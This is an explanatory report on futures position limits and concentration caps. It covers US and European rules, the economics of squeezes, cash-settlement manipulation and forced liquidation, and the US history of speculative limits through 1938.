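# Position limits and other caps on how much one trader may hold

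## What is a position limit, and what is it meant to prevent?

A position limit is the largest number of contracts one trader may hold in a market. Most position limits apply to futures on commodities such as wheat, crude oil and silver. A trader who exceeds a limit without an exemption breaks the rules, regardless of the trader's intent or whether the price moved. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures since 1975, sets some limits and the exchanges set the rest. In this report, "concentration cap" means any rule that restricts one participant's holding or share, including position limits and caps on how much one bidder may win in a government bond auction.

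### One wheat contract

A futures contract is a standard agreement to buy or sell a fixed quantity on a later date at a price the two sides set today. For example, each Chicago wheat contract covers 5,000 bushels (about 136 tonnes) of soft red winter wheat, and contracts expire in March, May, July, September and December, according to *Chicago SRW Wheat Futures*, the specification sheet from the exchange's operator, CME Group.

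Suppose that in January a miller buys one July wheat contract at $6.00 a bushel and a farmer sells it. The miller is "long" and gains if the price rises, while the farmer is "short" and gains if it falls. If the July price rises to $6.50, the miller gains $2,500 and the farmer loses $2,500. This suits both of them, because the gain offsets the higher price the miller pays for real grain, and the higher price the farmer receives offsets the loss, so each has fixed a price in advance. Either can leave early by making the opposite trade. A fund that doesn't deal in real grain can also take either side.

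Open interest is the number of contracts outstanding. If the miller has bought 10 contracts from the farmer and nobody else has traded, open interest is 10, because each contract counts once even though it has both a buyer and a seller. A fund then buys 5 from a grain merchant, and open interest rises to 15. If the miller then sells its 10 to the fund, open interest stays at 15, even though the fund now holds every long contract in the market.

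Chicago wheat futures are settled by physical delivery. Trading in the July contract stops on the business day before 15 July. Within two business days, anyone still short must deliver wheat of the right grade or a document for it, such as a warehouse receipt. Anyone still long must pay and take the wheat. Other contracts are settled in cash, which means one side pays the other a sum that depends on a reference price, without delivery.

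The spot month is the period just before a contract expires, when delivery takes place. Its start varies by contract. CME Group, for example, applies the spot-month limit for its spring wheat contract from the close of trading two business days before the delivery month begins.

Traders can also get the same exposure away from the exchange, through private over-the-counter (OTC) contracts. A merchant and a bank might agree on a swap that pays the merchant when July wheat rises above $6.00. In *Position Limits, Excessive Speculation and the Dodd-Frank Act*, the University of Illinois economist Paul Peterson (2012) pointed out that swaps then had no position limits, although some were near-copies of futures. Federal limits now generally count OTC swaps together with exchange contracts, but only if the swap's material terms are identical to those of a contract already under a limit.

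### Limits, accountability levels, reports and auction caps

The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* gives the current federal limits for Chicago wheat as 1,200 contracts in the spot month and 19,300 outside it, both for any single month and for all months combined. Those limits equal 6 million and 96.5 million bushels, or roughly 163,000 and 2.6 million tonnes. They apply to a trader's net position, long or short, and options count according to how strongly they respond to the futures price. Twenty-five commodity contracts have a federal limit in the spot month, but only nine, all agricultural, also have one outside it. For the other sixteen, exchanges must set either their own non-spot limit or an accountability level.

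An accountability level is less strict than a position limit. According to the CFTC's *Speculative Limits, Hedging, and Aggregation in Commodity Futures and Options* (2004), a trader who reaches the level faces no maximum, but must explain the position if the exchange asks and, in many markets, must stop adding to it if the exchange so orders. The exchange may also order the trader to reduce it. Accountability levels suit markets where the underlying supply is practically unlimited, as with many financial contracts. Peterson noted that metals and energy contracts often have an accountability level for most of their life and a hard limit in the spot month.

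The CFTC could hardly enforce a position limit without large-trader reporting, which does not itself restrict how much a trader may hold. A trader can spread a position over several brokers, none of whom sees the whole. Brokers send the agency a daily report on every customer whose position in any one contract month has reached a set size, and the report must cover that customer's positions in all months of the commodity. The agency then combines accounts that belong to the same trader.

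According to TreasuryDirect's *Auction Rules & Process FAQs*, no competitive bidder in a US government debt auction may end up with more than 35 percent of the amount on offer, including what the bidder already holds or has contracted to receive. In a $40 billion auction the cap is $14 billion, so a dealer with a reportable net long position of $4 billion could win at most $10 billion more. The Treasury can set the cap as a percentage because it knows how much it is selling. Futures have no fixed supply (two willing traders can create a new contract at any moment), so regulators calculate a share of something else, usually the deliverable grain or the open interest, and publish the limit as a number of contracts.

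Margin is a deposit against losses, and a trader who can afford it may keep adding contracts. Price limits and trading halts restrict the whole market for a day or a few minutes, regardless of who holds the positions.

The specification sheet for spring wheat futures at another exchange operator, MIAX (2025), shows the difference. For most of the contract's life, the price may move no more than 60 cents a bushel in a day. In the spot month, that price limit is removed and the position limit drops to 1,200 contracts. The futures price can therefore follow the price of physical wheat near delivery, while the limit on each trader's holdings is at its strictest.

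### Three purposes, three different caps

The US rules rest on section 6a of title 7 of the U.S. Code, the core of which dates from 1936. In it, Congress condemned "excessive speculation" in a commodity "causing sudden or unreasonable fluctuations or unwarranted changes in the price". In 2010 it added four aims for the CFTC to pursue as far as practicable. Limits should curb excessive speculation and deter manipulation, squeezes and corners, but not be so tight that hedgers have too few traders to deal with or the market stops discovering prices.

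Preventing forced liquidation is a third purpose of position limits, found in the European account but not among the two purposes in the American statute. A single limit can't serve all three, though people often cite them together as if it could.

In a corner, one trader controls both the contracts and the wheat that could satisfy them, and can dictate the price to sellers who have nothing to deliver. In a squeeze, the sellers can still deliver, but only at great cost. The danger in both cases comes at the end of the contract's life, when short sellers can no longer wait for more grain to arrive. A cap meant to prevent corners and squeezes is therefore tight, applies in the spot month, and depends on deliverable supply. The CFTC sets each spot-month limit at or below 25 percent of its estimate of that supply, so a speculator at the limit can demand at most a quarter of the estimated deliverable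 wheat. The Chicago wheat limit of 1,200 contracts implies an estimate of at least 4,800 contracts, or 24 million bushels.

How strict the cap is depends on which wheat the estimate counts. The CFTC's *Futures Glossary* distinguishes all the supply that meets a contract's terms from the part that is in position for delivery and otherwise available. Wheat that an exporter has already promised to a ship may meet the quality standard, but a short seller can't obtain it to deliver in July. If the estimate includes that wheat, the cap lets a trader hold a larger position relative to the available supply than it appears to.

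The CFTC also does not let traders subtract cash-settled contracts from deliverable ones in the spot month. Otherwise a trader could buy far more than 1,200 deliverable contracts, sell the same number of cash-settled ones, report a net position of zero and still be entitled to the grain. The limit applies to each kind separately, so a speculator may hold 1,200 of each.

Preventing "excessive speculation" calls for a different kind of limit. If heavy speculative buying can distort prices at any time, a limit that applies only in the last weeks of a contract comes too late, so it has to cover all months. Congress never said at what size speculation becomes excessive, so the CFTC uses a formula that generally sets the limit at 10 percent of the first 50,000 contracts of open interest plus 2.5 percent of the rest. Under this formula, the all-months wheat limit of 19,300 contracts corresponds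 to open interest of about 622,000 contracts, of which one speculator may hold about 3 percent. Since 2004, the spot-month limit for wheat has doubled from 600 contracts, while the all-months limit has nearly quintupled from 4,000.

However, a cap on individual traders serves this purpose poorly. A limit of 19,300 contracts stops one fund from holding 40,000, but it doesn't stop forty funds from holding 1,000 each, and their combined buying could push the price just as far. If the worry is the total amount of speculation, the logical remedy is a ceiling on speculators as a class, and the statute lets the CFTC set limits for a "group or class of traders".

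The harm from a forced liquidation depends on the size of the position relative to trading in the market. Suppose a fund is long 10,000 wheat contracts and cannot pay its losses, so its broker has to sell them all. In a contract month that trades 100,000 contracts a day, the sale is a tenth of one day's trading. In a month that trades 5,000 a day, it equals two full days' trading, and the falling price may ruin other holders, whose brokers then have to sell as well. A cap meant to limit this harm should follow market depth, which is the amount that others will buy or sell without a large change in price, and should shrink as trading thins out. Open interest, the number of contracts that people hold, is a rough substitute for depth because it is a poor guide to how much others would buy when prices are falling.

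This purpose also weakens the usual case for exempting hedgers. A grain company that hedges its stocks is not speculating and may have little interest in a squeeze, but if it runs out of cash, its sales affect the market as much as a fund's would. US practice makes some allowance for this. According to Peterson, a hedger's exemption is temporary and always comes with its own higher limit and a timetable for reducing the position.

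### What the European regulator expects of limits

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the European Union's national market regulators, replied to a European Commission consultation on the subject in May 2025. ESMA (2025) sees the most benefit from position limits in the spot month, where they support orderly pricing and settlement. It also accepts the liquidation argument for both the spot month and later months.

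ESMA is more reserved about market abuse. A limit can keep a trader from using a dominant position to fix an artificial price, and it reduces what a manipulator or an insider stands to gain. In wheat, someone who pushes the price up by 20 cents makes $1.2 million on 1,200 contracts and $12 million on 12,000. But ESMA regards these effects as indirect and does not count limits as a means of preventing abuse in their own right. It adds that a large position is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing. ESMA's argument is based on incentives, and it offers no count of manipulations that a limit has stopped. Still, it claims noticeably less than the American statute's "deter and prevent", and it has no obvious reason to play down its own rules.

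ESMA also opposes separate limits for different types of trader, because it considers the risks of abuse and disorderly pricing to be the same whoever holds the position. Only separate limits would restrain speculators as a group. Its opposition is consistent with its stated purposes for limits, which do not include preventing excessive speculation.

*Consumer Protection Position Limits* (2025), a fact sheet from Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, argues that limits keep petrol prices in check and food costs stable, because without them traders could hoard contracts and create artificial shortages. ESMA, by contrast, says flatly that the purpose of limits is not to cap prices. A limit that prevents a squeeze does spare buyers an inflated price, but beyond that the campaigners' claim goes too far. Limits apply to short positions as well as long ones, so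 they can also stop a trader from driving the price of wheat down. And after a failed harvest, bread will cost more however small each trader's position is.

Position limits can also do harm. ESMA warns that badly calibrated limits can impair price formation by keeping out people who would otherwise trade. Peterson recounts that until the 1970s, American regulators also capped how many contracts a person could trade in a day. They dropped that cap because it held back trading in the busiest periods, when traders willing to take the other side were most needed. The CFTC considers position limits unnecessary for major currencies because the underlying market is so deep that the threat of manipulation is very low.

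## How can one large position distort a price?

For most of a futures contract's life, a trader with a huge position has little control over the price, because anyone who thinks the price is too high can sell new contracts. Size starts to matter when the position is large relative to the supply of the physical commodity at delivery, the small set of trades that fix the reference price in a cash-settled contract, or the number of willing buyers in a forced sale.

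### Why short sellers pay up at delivery

A short seller whose contract is about to expire can either deliver the goods or buy the contract back. *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017) bases its theory of the squeeze on that choice. No short seller will pay more to get out than delivery would cost, so the cost of delivery limits what a long holder can charge. If the delivery warehouse held unlimited wheat at $6.00 a bushel, a long holder who asked for $6.10 would receive wheat instead.

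A trader with a large long position gains power over the price when each further delivery costs more than the one before. Futures contracts name one or a few delivery places, and the first loads come from stocks already there. Later loads come from further away, and sellers have to outbid the people who would otherwise have used them. Transport is the usual obstacle for bulky goods, but other bottlenecks have the same effect. Silver is cheap to ship, but a trader could corner it in 1998 because London had too little capacity to assay metal (test its purity), which limited how much silver sellers could make deliverable in time.

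The trader with the long position must also be able to store the goods delivered. Otherwise the sellers could buy the same goods back and deliver them again. A trader who owns no power stations can't squeeze electricity, because they can't store it.

A squeeze has a cost for the trader who runs it. Large amounts of goods arrive at the delivery point, the artificial demand stops, and the local price drops. Traders call selling off this glut "burying the corpse". A trader who misjudges how much will arrive can lose heavily. According to Pirrong, this happened in the Leiter wheat corner of 1898 and again when BP cornered propane in 2004.

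### A worked squeeze

Suppose a trader has bought 6,000 contracts at $100, each for one unit. Sellers can deliver 2,000 units at a cost of $100 each. Each unit beyond that costs them one cent more than the last, so the 3,000th unit costs $110. The trader can resell any delivered units for $95 each.

If the trader takes q units, with q above 2,000, the last one costs 100 + 0.01(q − 2,000) dollars to deliver. Sellers will pay the same price to buy back the other 6,000 − q contracts. The trader gains the price increase on every contract sold back and loses $5 on every unit delivered:

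profit = (6,000 − q) × 0.01(q − 2,000) − 5q

| Units taken | Price | Gain on contracts sold back | Loss on units resold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $100.00 | $0 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
| 3,000 | $110.00 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 3,750 | $117.50 | $39,375 | $18,750 | $20,625 |
| 4,500 | $125.00 | $37,500 | $22,500 | $15,000 |
| 5,500 | $135.00 | $17,500 | $27,500 | −$10,000 |

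Each extra unit raises the price by a cent on all the contracts the trader still has to sell, but it uses up one of those contracts and adds $5 to the resale loss. Profit peaks where 75 − 0.02q = 0, at 3,750 units. The trader loses money below about 2,314 units or above about 5,186. If the resale price is below about $89.28, no quantity is profitable.

The sellers lose about $54,700 between them, while the trader gains $20,625. Whoever buys the surplus at $95 gets $18,750 of the difference. The remaining $15,300 or so covers the cost of bringing in units that were not needed at the delivery point.

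A cap of 25 percent of deliverable supply, the ceiling for American spot-month limits, would let one trader hold 500 contracts and demand 500 units. Sellers can supply all of those at $100, so that trader has no power over the price. But twelve such traders acting together would again hold 6,000 contracts and could run the same squeeze. Five would be enough to move the price, because together they would hold more than the deliverable supply. Nine could break even, and ten could make money.

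Twelve traders who do not cooperate are much less dangerous, even if each holds 500 contracts. A trader who takes one more unit loses $5 on it and raises the price of at most 499 of his other contracts by a cent each, a gain of no more than $4.99. Each would rather leave the costly deliveries to the others, so nobody starts. The cap therefore works only if the regulator can tell whether traders are acting together. For the same reason, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that limits must apply to the combined total across linked accounts and related contracts, in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, a theoretical study of betting on real-world events with borrowed money.

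The example assumes that everyone settles at a single moment, that the trader knows the cost of every delivery, and that the resale price stays at $95 however large the glut. It also assumes that storage and finance cost nothing, that the sellers can't buy from other long holders, and that no exchange or court steps in. Finally, it leaves out the trader's other positions and sales. Traders who have sold a later futures month have more reason to squeeze, because they gain when the glut lowers that month's price. So do traders who have already sold the goods to a customer at a fixed price, because the glut doesn't reduce what they are paid.

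The largest omission is how anyone could buy 6,000 contracts at $100. Sellers who expected the squeeze would ask for the squeezed price from the start, and the scheme would lose money. Pirrong's explanation is that the noise of ordinary trading hides the purchases. A busy futures market is therefore easier to squeeze than a quiet one, if its delivery point is small.

In 1989 the agricultural company Ferruzzi built up a position in Chicago soybeans of five times the deliverable supply, while accounting for less than one percent of trading in the July contract. The general price of soybeans fell during the squeeze, so Pirrong looked at relative prices instead. He used later futures months, soybean products and cash prices outside Chicago to predict the July price, and found that the actual price was well above the prediction. When the contract expired, the Chicago price went from level with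 New Orleans to 50 cents a bushel below it. Before then, some barges had been carrying soybeans up the Illinois River to Chicago while others carried soybeans down it. This is strong evidence that the position distorted the price, because an ordinary shortage would not normally fill the warehouses with soybeans and then end on the day a contract expired.

A trader with a large short position can instead push the price down by delivering too much. In 1955 and 1956 the speculator Vincent Kosuga sold onion futures, bought onions and delivered so many to Chicago that at one point the onions were worth less than their bags. Such cases are rare, and the few on record mostly involve perishable goods, which buyers can't store until the price recovers.

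### Pushing a cash-settlement price

Pirrong argues that a trader can still squeeze a market when contracts settle in cash instead of by delivery, though many people have concluded otherwise. A trader with a long position who could profit by demanding 3,750 units at delivery can instead buy 3,750 units in the physical market, which raises the price at which the contracts settle. Cash settlement can even make the squeeze easier. Sellers who may deliver at several places will choose the cheapest, whereas a trader who wants to raise a cash index will buy wherever supply is tightest.

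According to Ledgerwood and Verlinda's *Derivatives’ Roles in Manipulation*, pushing a price is profitable if it costs less than the price change multiplied by the size of the position that settles on that price.

Suppose each unit bought raises the reference price by a tenth of a cent, and the trader pays the raised price for every unit and later resells at the old one. With 10,000 long contracts of one unit each, the trader profits most by buying 5,000 units. This raises the price by $5, so the trader loses $25,000 on the purchases and gains $50,000 on the contracts, for a profit of $25,000. With 1,000 contracts, the most profitable purchase is 500 units, which raises the price by 50 cents and yields a profit of $250. A position one-tenth the size cuts the distortion by 90 percent and the profit by 99 percent. If the market were ten times as deep, the trader with 10,000 contracts would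 also raise the price by 50 cents.

In a 1992 model by Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi, which Pirrong describes, a trader can build a large position without moving the price much against themselves because they buy the contracts when nobody has private information and prices hardly react to orders. At settlement, some people do have private information, so other traders treat any large order as a possible sign of news and adjust their prices.

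A sensible cap for a cash-settled contract depends on how easily trades move the reference price. *Position limits for cash‐settled derivative contracts* (Dutt and Harris, 2005) presents a model that regulators can use to set such caps, based on microstructure theory, the study of how trading moves prices. The caps apply to the positions that traders carry into final settlement, because trading in the underlying market just before settlement can change what those positions pay.

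The model also covers hedgers who don't intend to manipulate prices. A dealer who holds shares against a cash-settled contract may sell them all at settlement without caring about the price, because gains on the contract offset any losses on the shares. Such sales make the underlying market more volatile. Dutt and Harris present position limits as a remedy when surveillance is insufficient.

Dutt and Harris then compared the limits in force with those their model implied and found the two largely inconsistent. That suggests the people who set the limits had not based them on the cost of moving the settlement price, but it doesn't show that traders exploited the gap. Some current American limits are still set on a different basis. The CFTC ties even the spot-month limit for cash-settled Chicago wheat contracts to deliverable supply.

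The reference market can be far smaller than the market for contracts that depend on it. Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, describes a Houston natural gas index based on trades of about 1.4 million MMBtu a week (an MMBtu is a million British thermal units). For many delivery months, open interest in the futures that settled on this index exceeded 75 million MMBtu, more than fifty times the weekly volume traded.

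In Zhang's model, traders on both sides push the price in the direction that benefits their own positions. This makes the settlement price noisy and the contract a poorer hedge, and it can leave those traders worse off too. In some settings, a cap on their positions would benefit everyone. Competition among traders also reduces the distortion. In the example above, ten independent traders with 1,000 contracts each would raise the price by about 91 cents in total, compared with the $5 that a single holder of all 10,000 would choose.

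Traders call heavy buying or selling in the settlement period "banging the close". The hedge fund Amaranth did it in natural gas in 2006. In 2008 the CFTC accused the trading firm Optiver of doing it in crude oil, gasoline and heating oil and of making between $1 million and $2 million from it. Pirrong points out that prices of contracts for later months also moved, which changed the value of other people's positions by far more than Optiver earned.

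### Corn traders in the last minute

Court cases show that some traders push settlement prices but can't show whether those with larger positions generally push harder. Onur and Reiffen (2018), in *The Effect of Settlement Rules on the Incentive to Bang the Close*, tested this on Chicago corn futures, using the CFTC's confidential trading records. Corn is a deliverable contract, but the exchange also sets a daily settlement price, which determines how much margin each side pays or gets back overnight. On a 5,000-bushel contract, a change of five cents per bushel is worth $250.

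Until 25 June 2012, the exchange calculated the price only from trades made on its floor in the last minute of trading. At the time, the floor handled just over a tenth of all corn trading. From that date the exchange counted electronic trades too, so a trader had to move a much larger market to get the same result.

The study covers trades in the main corn contract from March to October 2012. For the period before the change, Onur and Reiffen also reconstructed the minute-by-minute positions of the 208 traders who made 96 percent of the floor trades in the last minute.

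Before the change, the floor's share of trading jumped to over 30 percent in that minute. Afterwards it was below 13 percent, about the same as during the rest of the day. The last-minute price move also reversed by the next morning less often, on 48.7 percent of days, down from 57.3 percent. The typical move within the minute (the standard deviation) fell from 5.7 cents to 1.5 cents.

According to the estimates, traders who entered the last minute short were more likely to be selling on the floor than those who entered it long. A trader with no position was selling in about 53 percent of floor trades. The figure was 57 percent for a trader who was 2,000 contracts short, a typical position for a large institution, and 49 percent for one who was 2,000 long. At the largest positions, about 12,000 contracts, shorts were about 45 percentage points more likely than longs to be selling. The pattern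 was reversed on the electronic system, whose trades did not yet count. Traders with larger losses since the previous day also accepted worse prices on the floor, as one would expect if they wanted to reduce their next margin payment.

The 208 traders' total last-minute trading fell by nearly 70 percent after June. Some of them may have traded late for an innocent reason: they had promised clients the settlement price and needed to trade as close to it as possible. But those traders would have moved to the electronic system rather than traded less. A general move away from the floor doesn't explain the decline either, because live cattle futures, whose rule had not changed, showed no similar drop.

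The price tests did not support the prediction that traders would accept worse prices on Fridays, when margin paid is tied up for three days. The records also can't show what anyone intended. Still, the difference between floor and electronic trades is hard to explain unless traders cared about the settlement price itself.

The exchange made this improvement by counting more trades, which made the price harder to move, and it did not depend on a tighter position limit. A better reference price can therefore prevent some of the same distortion as a cap. According to CME Group's *Corn*, the exchange now uses only electronic trades, still from a single minute.

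### A position too large to sell

A large position can also distort the price against its holder's wishes, by forcing a sale. Suppose a fund holds 10,000 one-unit contracts at $100, backed by $100,000 of its own money, and its broker requires at least $5 per contract. If bad news lowers the price to $94, the fund loses $60,000. The remaining $40,000 is enough for only 8,000 contracts, so the fund must sell 2,000.

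If each contract sold lowers the price by a tenth of a cent, those sales take the price to $92 and leave the fund with $22,000, enough for 4,400 contracts. The fund sells another 3,600, which lowers the price to $88.40 and wipes out its remaining money. The broker sells the rest at prices down to $84 and is left with a $10,000 shortfall. The bad news justified a fall of $6, and the forced sales added $10. A fund one-tenth the size, financed in the same way, would have sold about 243 contracts and lowered the price by a further 24 cents.

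Other traders can deliberately make this worse. In a 2005 model by Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen, which Pirrong summarises, a trader who knows that a fund is near its limit sells first, drives the price down until the fund has to sell, and then buys back at a lower price. Nechepurenko adds that a trading venue invites such attacks if it uses prices from a thin market to decide when to close out customers' positions. Neither model measures how often this happens.

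Dividing the position among several holders may not help. If ten funds each held 1,000 contracts, with the same $10 behind each contract and the same broker's minimum, they would have to sell in the same steps and would push the price to the same $84, even without knowing of one another. A cap on each holder reduces this risk only if the holders differ, for instance if some have spare cash and can wait, or can buy while the others sell.

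## How did speculative limits begin in the United States?

American limits on speculators began during the First World War, when the government suspended trading in wheat futures and persuaded traders to accept a limit of 500,000 bushels each in corn futures. Herbert Hoover, who ran the wartime Food Administration, later told Congress that nobody had manipulated corn in that period and that hedging had carried on much as before. His testimony appears in Berkovitz (2009), *Position Limits and the Hedge Exemption, Brief Legislative History*, an account by the CFTC's general counsel.

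Grain prices collapsed after the war, with wheat falling 47 percent from its peak, according to Saleuddin (2017), in *The United States Federal Government and the Making of Modern Futures Markets*, a thesis based on the archives of the Chicago exchange and its regulators. Many farmers blamed speculators, especially short sellers, and wanted the limits back. The grain trade replied that prices had fallen for ordinary reasons. The president of the Kansas City exchange warned that any law would make hedging very difficult by reducing speculation. Grain companies that sell futures to hedge their stocks need buyers for those contracts.

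Hoover supported limits because he saw a danger in one person holding a dominant share. He did not think speculation was harmful in itself, because he thought small speculative trades tended to cancel out. This is an argument for capping each trader's position without capping the total.

### Two laws without limits

In May 1921 the House of Representatives passed a bill that required exchanges to limit speculative trading, but the Senate removed the requirement. The Future Trading Act, which became law that August, let the Secretary of Agriculture license exchanges as "contract markets." To drive trading onto licensed exchanges, it taxed grain futures traded anywhere else at 20 cents a bushel, or $1,000 on a 5,000-bushel contract.

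The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Hill v. Wallace* in May 1922 because Congress had used its taxing power to regulate. Chief Justice Taft hinted in his opinion that Congress could instead use its power over trade between states, and Congress took up that approach within days. The Grain Futures Act of September 1922 kept most of the earlier provisions but banned unlicensed trading instead of taxing it, and the Court upheld it in *Board of Trade v. Olsen* in April 1923. The act still gave the government no power to limit anyone's position.

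From 22 June 1923, the new Grain Futures Administration, part of the Department of Agriculture, required clearing firms to file daily reports on large traders under the 1922 Act. These were the forerunners of today's large-trader reports. The reporting threshold was 100,000, 200,000 or 500,000 bushels, depending on the period.

Critics complained that the reports scared away large buyers and so lowered prices. The Secretary of Agriculture suspended the reports twice, from February to November 1927 and from October 1932 to July 1933. After the first suspension, officials concluded that the reports had not discouraged buyers. During the second suspension, wheat, corn and oat futures fell to record lows, according to the CFTC's chronology. The price of wheat then more than doubled by July 1933. Prices moved so far in both directions that the episode doesn't show whether the reports had any effect.

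### What officials saw in the reports

Chicago wheat rose from about $1.10 a bushel in June 1924 to $2.00 in late January 1925, then fell by more than 50 cents in March. The Senate ordered an investigation. Hoffman, an economist who had worked with the regulator since 1924, reviewed the investigation's findings and later ones in *Grain Prices and the Futures Market* (1941), a survey for the Department of Agriculture.

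Thousands of people had probably speculated in May wheat, but only 302 had reached 100,000 bushels. Together they held 32.8 percent of long positions and 12.8 percent of short ones. Eight of the 302 had reached 2 million bushels, and those eight accounted for most of the changes in the group's position.

The officials found no concerted attempt to manipulate the market, but they blamed most of the erratic price movements on heavy trading by a few professionals and called for limits. The Federal Trade Commission reached a similar conclusion in 1926. It argued that a large enough trader could disturb prices, intentionally or not, and it wanted to cap each trader's open position while exempting hedgers.

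Hoffman explained how a large order could push up prices. A broker who had to buy 500,000 bushels might bid for 50,000, then another 50,000, and so on. Other traders in the pit would notice the repeated bids and guess who was behind them. Some would raise their asking prices, and others would start buying too.

The officials then compared the large speculators' combined net trading each day with the change in price. The table regroups Hoffman's figures by the size of that trading. Each cell gives the share of days on which the price rose when the speculators were net buyers or fell when they were net sellers.

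| Net trading in the day | Wheat, 1925–26 | Wheat, January–October 1927 | Corn, October 1924–September 1928 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 to 1 million bushels | 55% of 123 days | 40% of 65 days | 55% of 165 days |
| 1 to 2 million | 68% of 126 days | 63% of 30 days | 69% of 91 days |
| 2 to 3 million | 79% of 61 days | 62% of 13 days | 64% of 22 days |
| 3 million or more | 86% of 64 days | 90% of 10 days | 90% of 10 days |

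The match is little better than chance below a million bushels and close above 3 million, although two of the three figures are based on only ten days.

Hoffman argued that the trading had moved the price. He reasoned that if these traders could foresee price changes, they would have bought or sold a day earlier, and that four of the five most active in early 1925 failed to profit. This is a good argument against the idea that they simply predicted prices well, but it doesn't rule out that they reacted to the same news as everyone else or joined a price move that had already started. Daily totals can't show whether the trading or the price move came first.

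Officials had also focused on unusually turbulent years. Hoffman conceded that later studies gave weaker results, partly because the 1929 crash had left fewer large speculators. In July 1936 corn rose 30 cents a bushel while the leading speculators bought only 2 million bushels.

A modern test casts more doubt on the officials' case. Iorgulescu, Pütz and Siklos (2022), in *“Evil” Speculators?*, collected daily data on Chicago wheat and corn for 1921 to 1939 and analyzed it with a statistical model that allows volatility to change from day to day. They found that speculators adjusted their positions in response to past price movements, but no evidence that speculators made prices more volatile. The result counts against blaming speculators for the period's general turbulence, though one trader could still have moved the price on particular days.

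The reports were incomplete. Arthur Cutten, the best-known speculator of the time, spread his trades over 32 accounts at seven firms, in the names of friends and relatives. He kept each account at or below 495,000 bushels, just under the reporting threshold of 500,000. According to Time magazine, the government accused him of false or missing reports on 319 days in 1930 and 1931. He won in the Supreme Court in 1936 because the 1922 Act did not let officials pursue an offence after it had ended.

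### Farmers against the exchanges

Senator Arthur Capper introduced bills for position limits in every Congress from 1925 to 1931. In 1931 the head of the Grain Futures Administration, J. W. T. Duvel, testified that a single trader sometimes did 8, 10 or 15 percent of a day's business. He thought nobody should do as much as 10 percent, and proposed a limit of 2 million bushels, a figure dating from the 1925 investigation.

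In November 1932 wheat fell to 43 cents a bushel in Chicago, 81 percent below its price when futures trading reopened in 1920. Hoover, by then president, had publicly blamed a few short sellers that year. His successor, Franklin Roosevelt, asked Congress in 1934 to regulate the exchanges and curb "destructive speculation".

The Chicago Board of Trade told the Senate that it could not, in principle, accept limits on speculation. When asked why the exchange would give wide powers to one of its own committees but not to the government, its witness replied, "We think we can do a better job." Its vice president said that traders were more afraid of what a commission might do than of what the existing agency would do.

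Saleuddin argues that until 1933 the exchange's leaders often worked with officials in private, and that the industry had largely captured its regulator. This disputes the usual picture of populist politicians fighting a free market. Government pressure helped the leaders impose reforms on their own members, including a modern clearing house in 1926. He attributes the 1936 law to a later alliance between farm organisations and the regulator.

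The farmers' argument about the price level was weak. Hoffman attributed the long fall in grain prices largely to changes in supply and the general decline in prices after 1929, and partly to trade barriers. In early 1925 the largest speculators were mostly buyers, so a limit would have restrained the people farmers wanted in the market. The merchants could also cite these buyers, who held almost a third of the long side. By the mid-1930s, however, very few speculators held even 500,000 bushels, so a limit of 2 million could hardly have taken much trading out of the market.

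### The Commodity Exchange Act of 1936

The *Commodity Exchange Act*, which became law on 15 June 1936, extended regulation from grain to cotton, rice, mill feeds, butter, eggs and potatoes. It also banned options on all of these commodities.

Section 4a contains Congress's lasting finding that excessive speculation is an undue burden on trade between states. To reduce or prevent that burden, a commission of three cabinet members "shall" fix limits, after a hearing, as it "finds is necessary". Under this wording, the commission had to act but could judge what was needed. It could limit both a person's daily trading and their net position, and could set different limits for different commodities, markets and delivery months, or for buying and selling.

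According to Berkovitz, the commission did not have to show that speculation had already done harm, and it set its limits without finding this. He wrote as the agency's lawyer, but the statute's wording supports his reading, since it covers "preventing" a burden as well as ending one.

Congress also responded to Cutten by making traders themselves legally responsible for ensuring that their large positions were reported. They had to keep records naming everyone with an interest in the trades. Congress strengthened the provision against manipulation, which let officials prosecute manipulation after the event.

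No limit applied to a bona fide hedge, which the act defined narrowly. A merchant who owned 3 million bushels of wheat could sell futures for the same amount. A farmer could hedge the crop he expected to grow over the next twelve months, and a miller who had sold flour could buy wheat futures against the sale. But if a miller only expected to need wheat next year, buying futures to cover that need did not count as a hedge.

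In a 1954 complaint preserved by the CFTC, officials alleged that a maker of corn products had held a net long position of about 3.65 million bushels in April 1952. Only 207,000 bushels counted as hedging, and the rest was well over the limit of 2 million. In 1956, Congress widened the hedging exemption to cover what processors and manufacturers expected to need.

The exemption could also protect a trader who squeezed the market. In July 1926, when deliverable wheat was scarce, an exporter insisted on taking delivery in Chicago. In one week the July price rose from slightly below the September price to more than 13 cents above it. Hoffman found little sign that the exporter wanted anything except wheat to sell. Under the 1936 definition, an exporter who had already sold that wheat abroad would have counted as a hedger, exempt from any limit.

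### The limits of 1938 and the gaps they left

The commission issued the first federal limits on 22 December 1938, for wheat, corn, oats, barley, rye, flaxseed and grain sorghums. A speculator could hold a net position of no more than 2 million bushels in each grain, in one delivery month or in all months combined, and could buy or sell no more than 2 million bushels of it in a day. A trader who was long on one exchange and short in the same grain on another could hold up to 3 million bushels on one exchange, but still no more than 2 million in any one month.

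Two million bushels is 400 contracts, and the present all-months limit for Chicago wheat is 48 times as large. The commission used the same number for all seven grains, although their markets differed greatly in size. Based on Hoffman's averages for 1923 to 1938, the position limit equalled about 1.8 percent of open interest in Chicago wheat and 3.6 percent in corn. The daily cap equalled about 6 percent of average trading in wheat but 15 percent in corn, more than the share Duvel had considered unacceptable. Berkovitz mentions no lower limit for the delivery month, when squeezes occur.

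The commission set a limit for cotton in 1940 and one for soybeans in 1951. It also set limits for lard, onions, eggs and potatoes. It introduced limits for soybean oil and other fats in 1953, later stopped enforcing them, and revoked them in 1968. Congress banned onion futures in 1958, after the Kosuga affair.

Butter and wool never had federal limits, although both were on the statutory list, and Berkovitz gives no reason. Cattle, hogs and pork bellies joined the list only in 1968. By then the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had set its own limits on them, and Berkovitz thinks this helps explain why they never got federal limits. Metals were not on the list. Silver futures had traded since 1933 without federal regulation, according to the CFTC's *Speculative Position Limits and Metals*. The commission also could not order an exchange to set its own limits.

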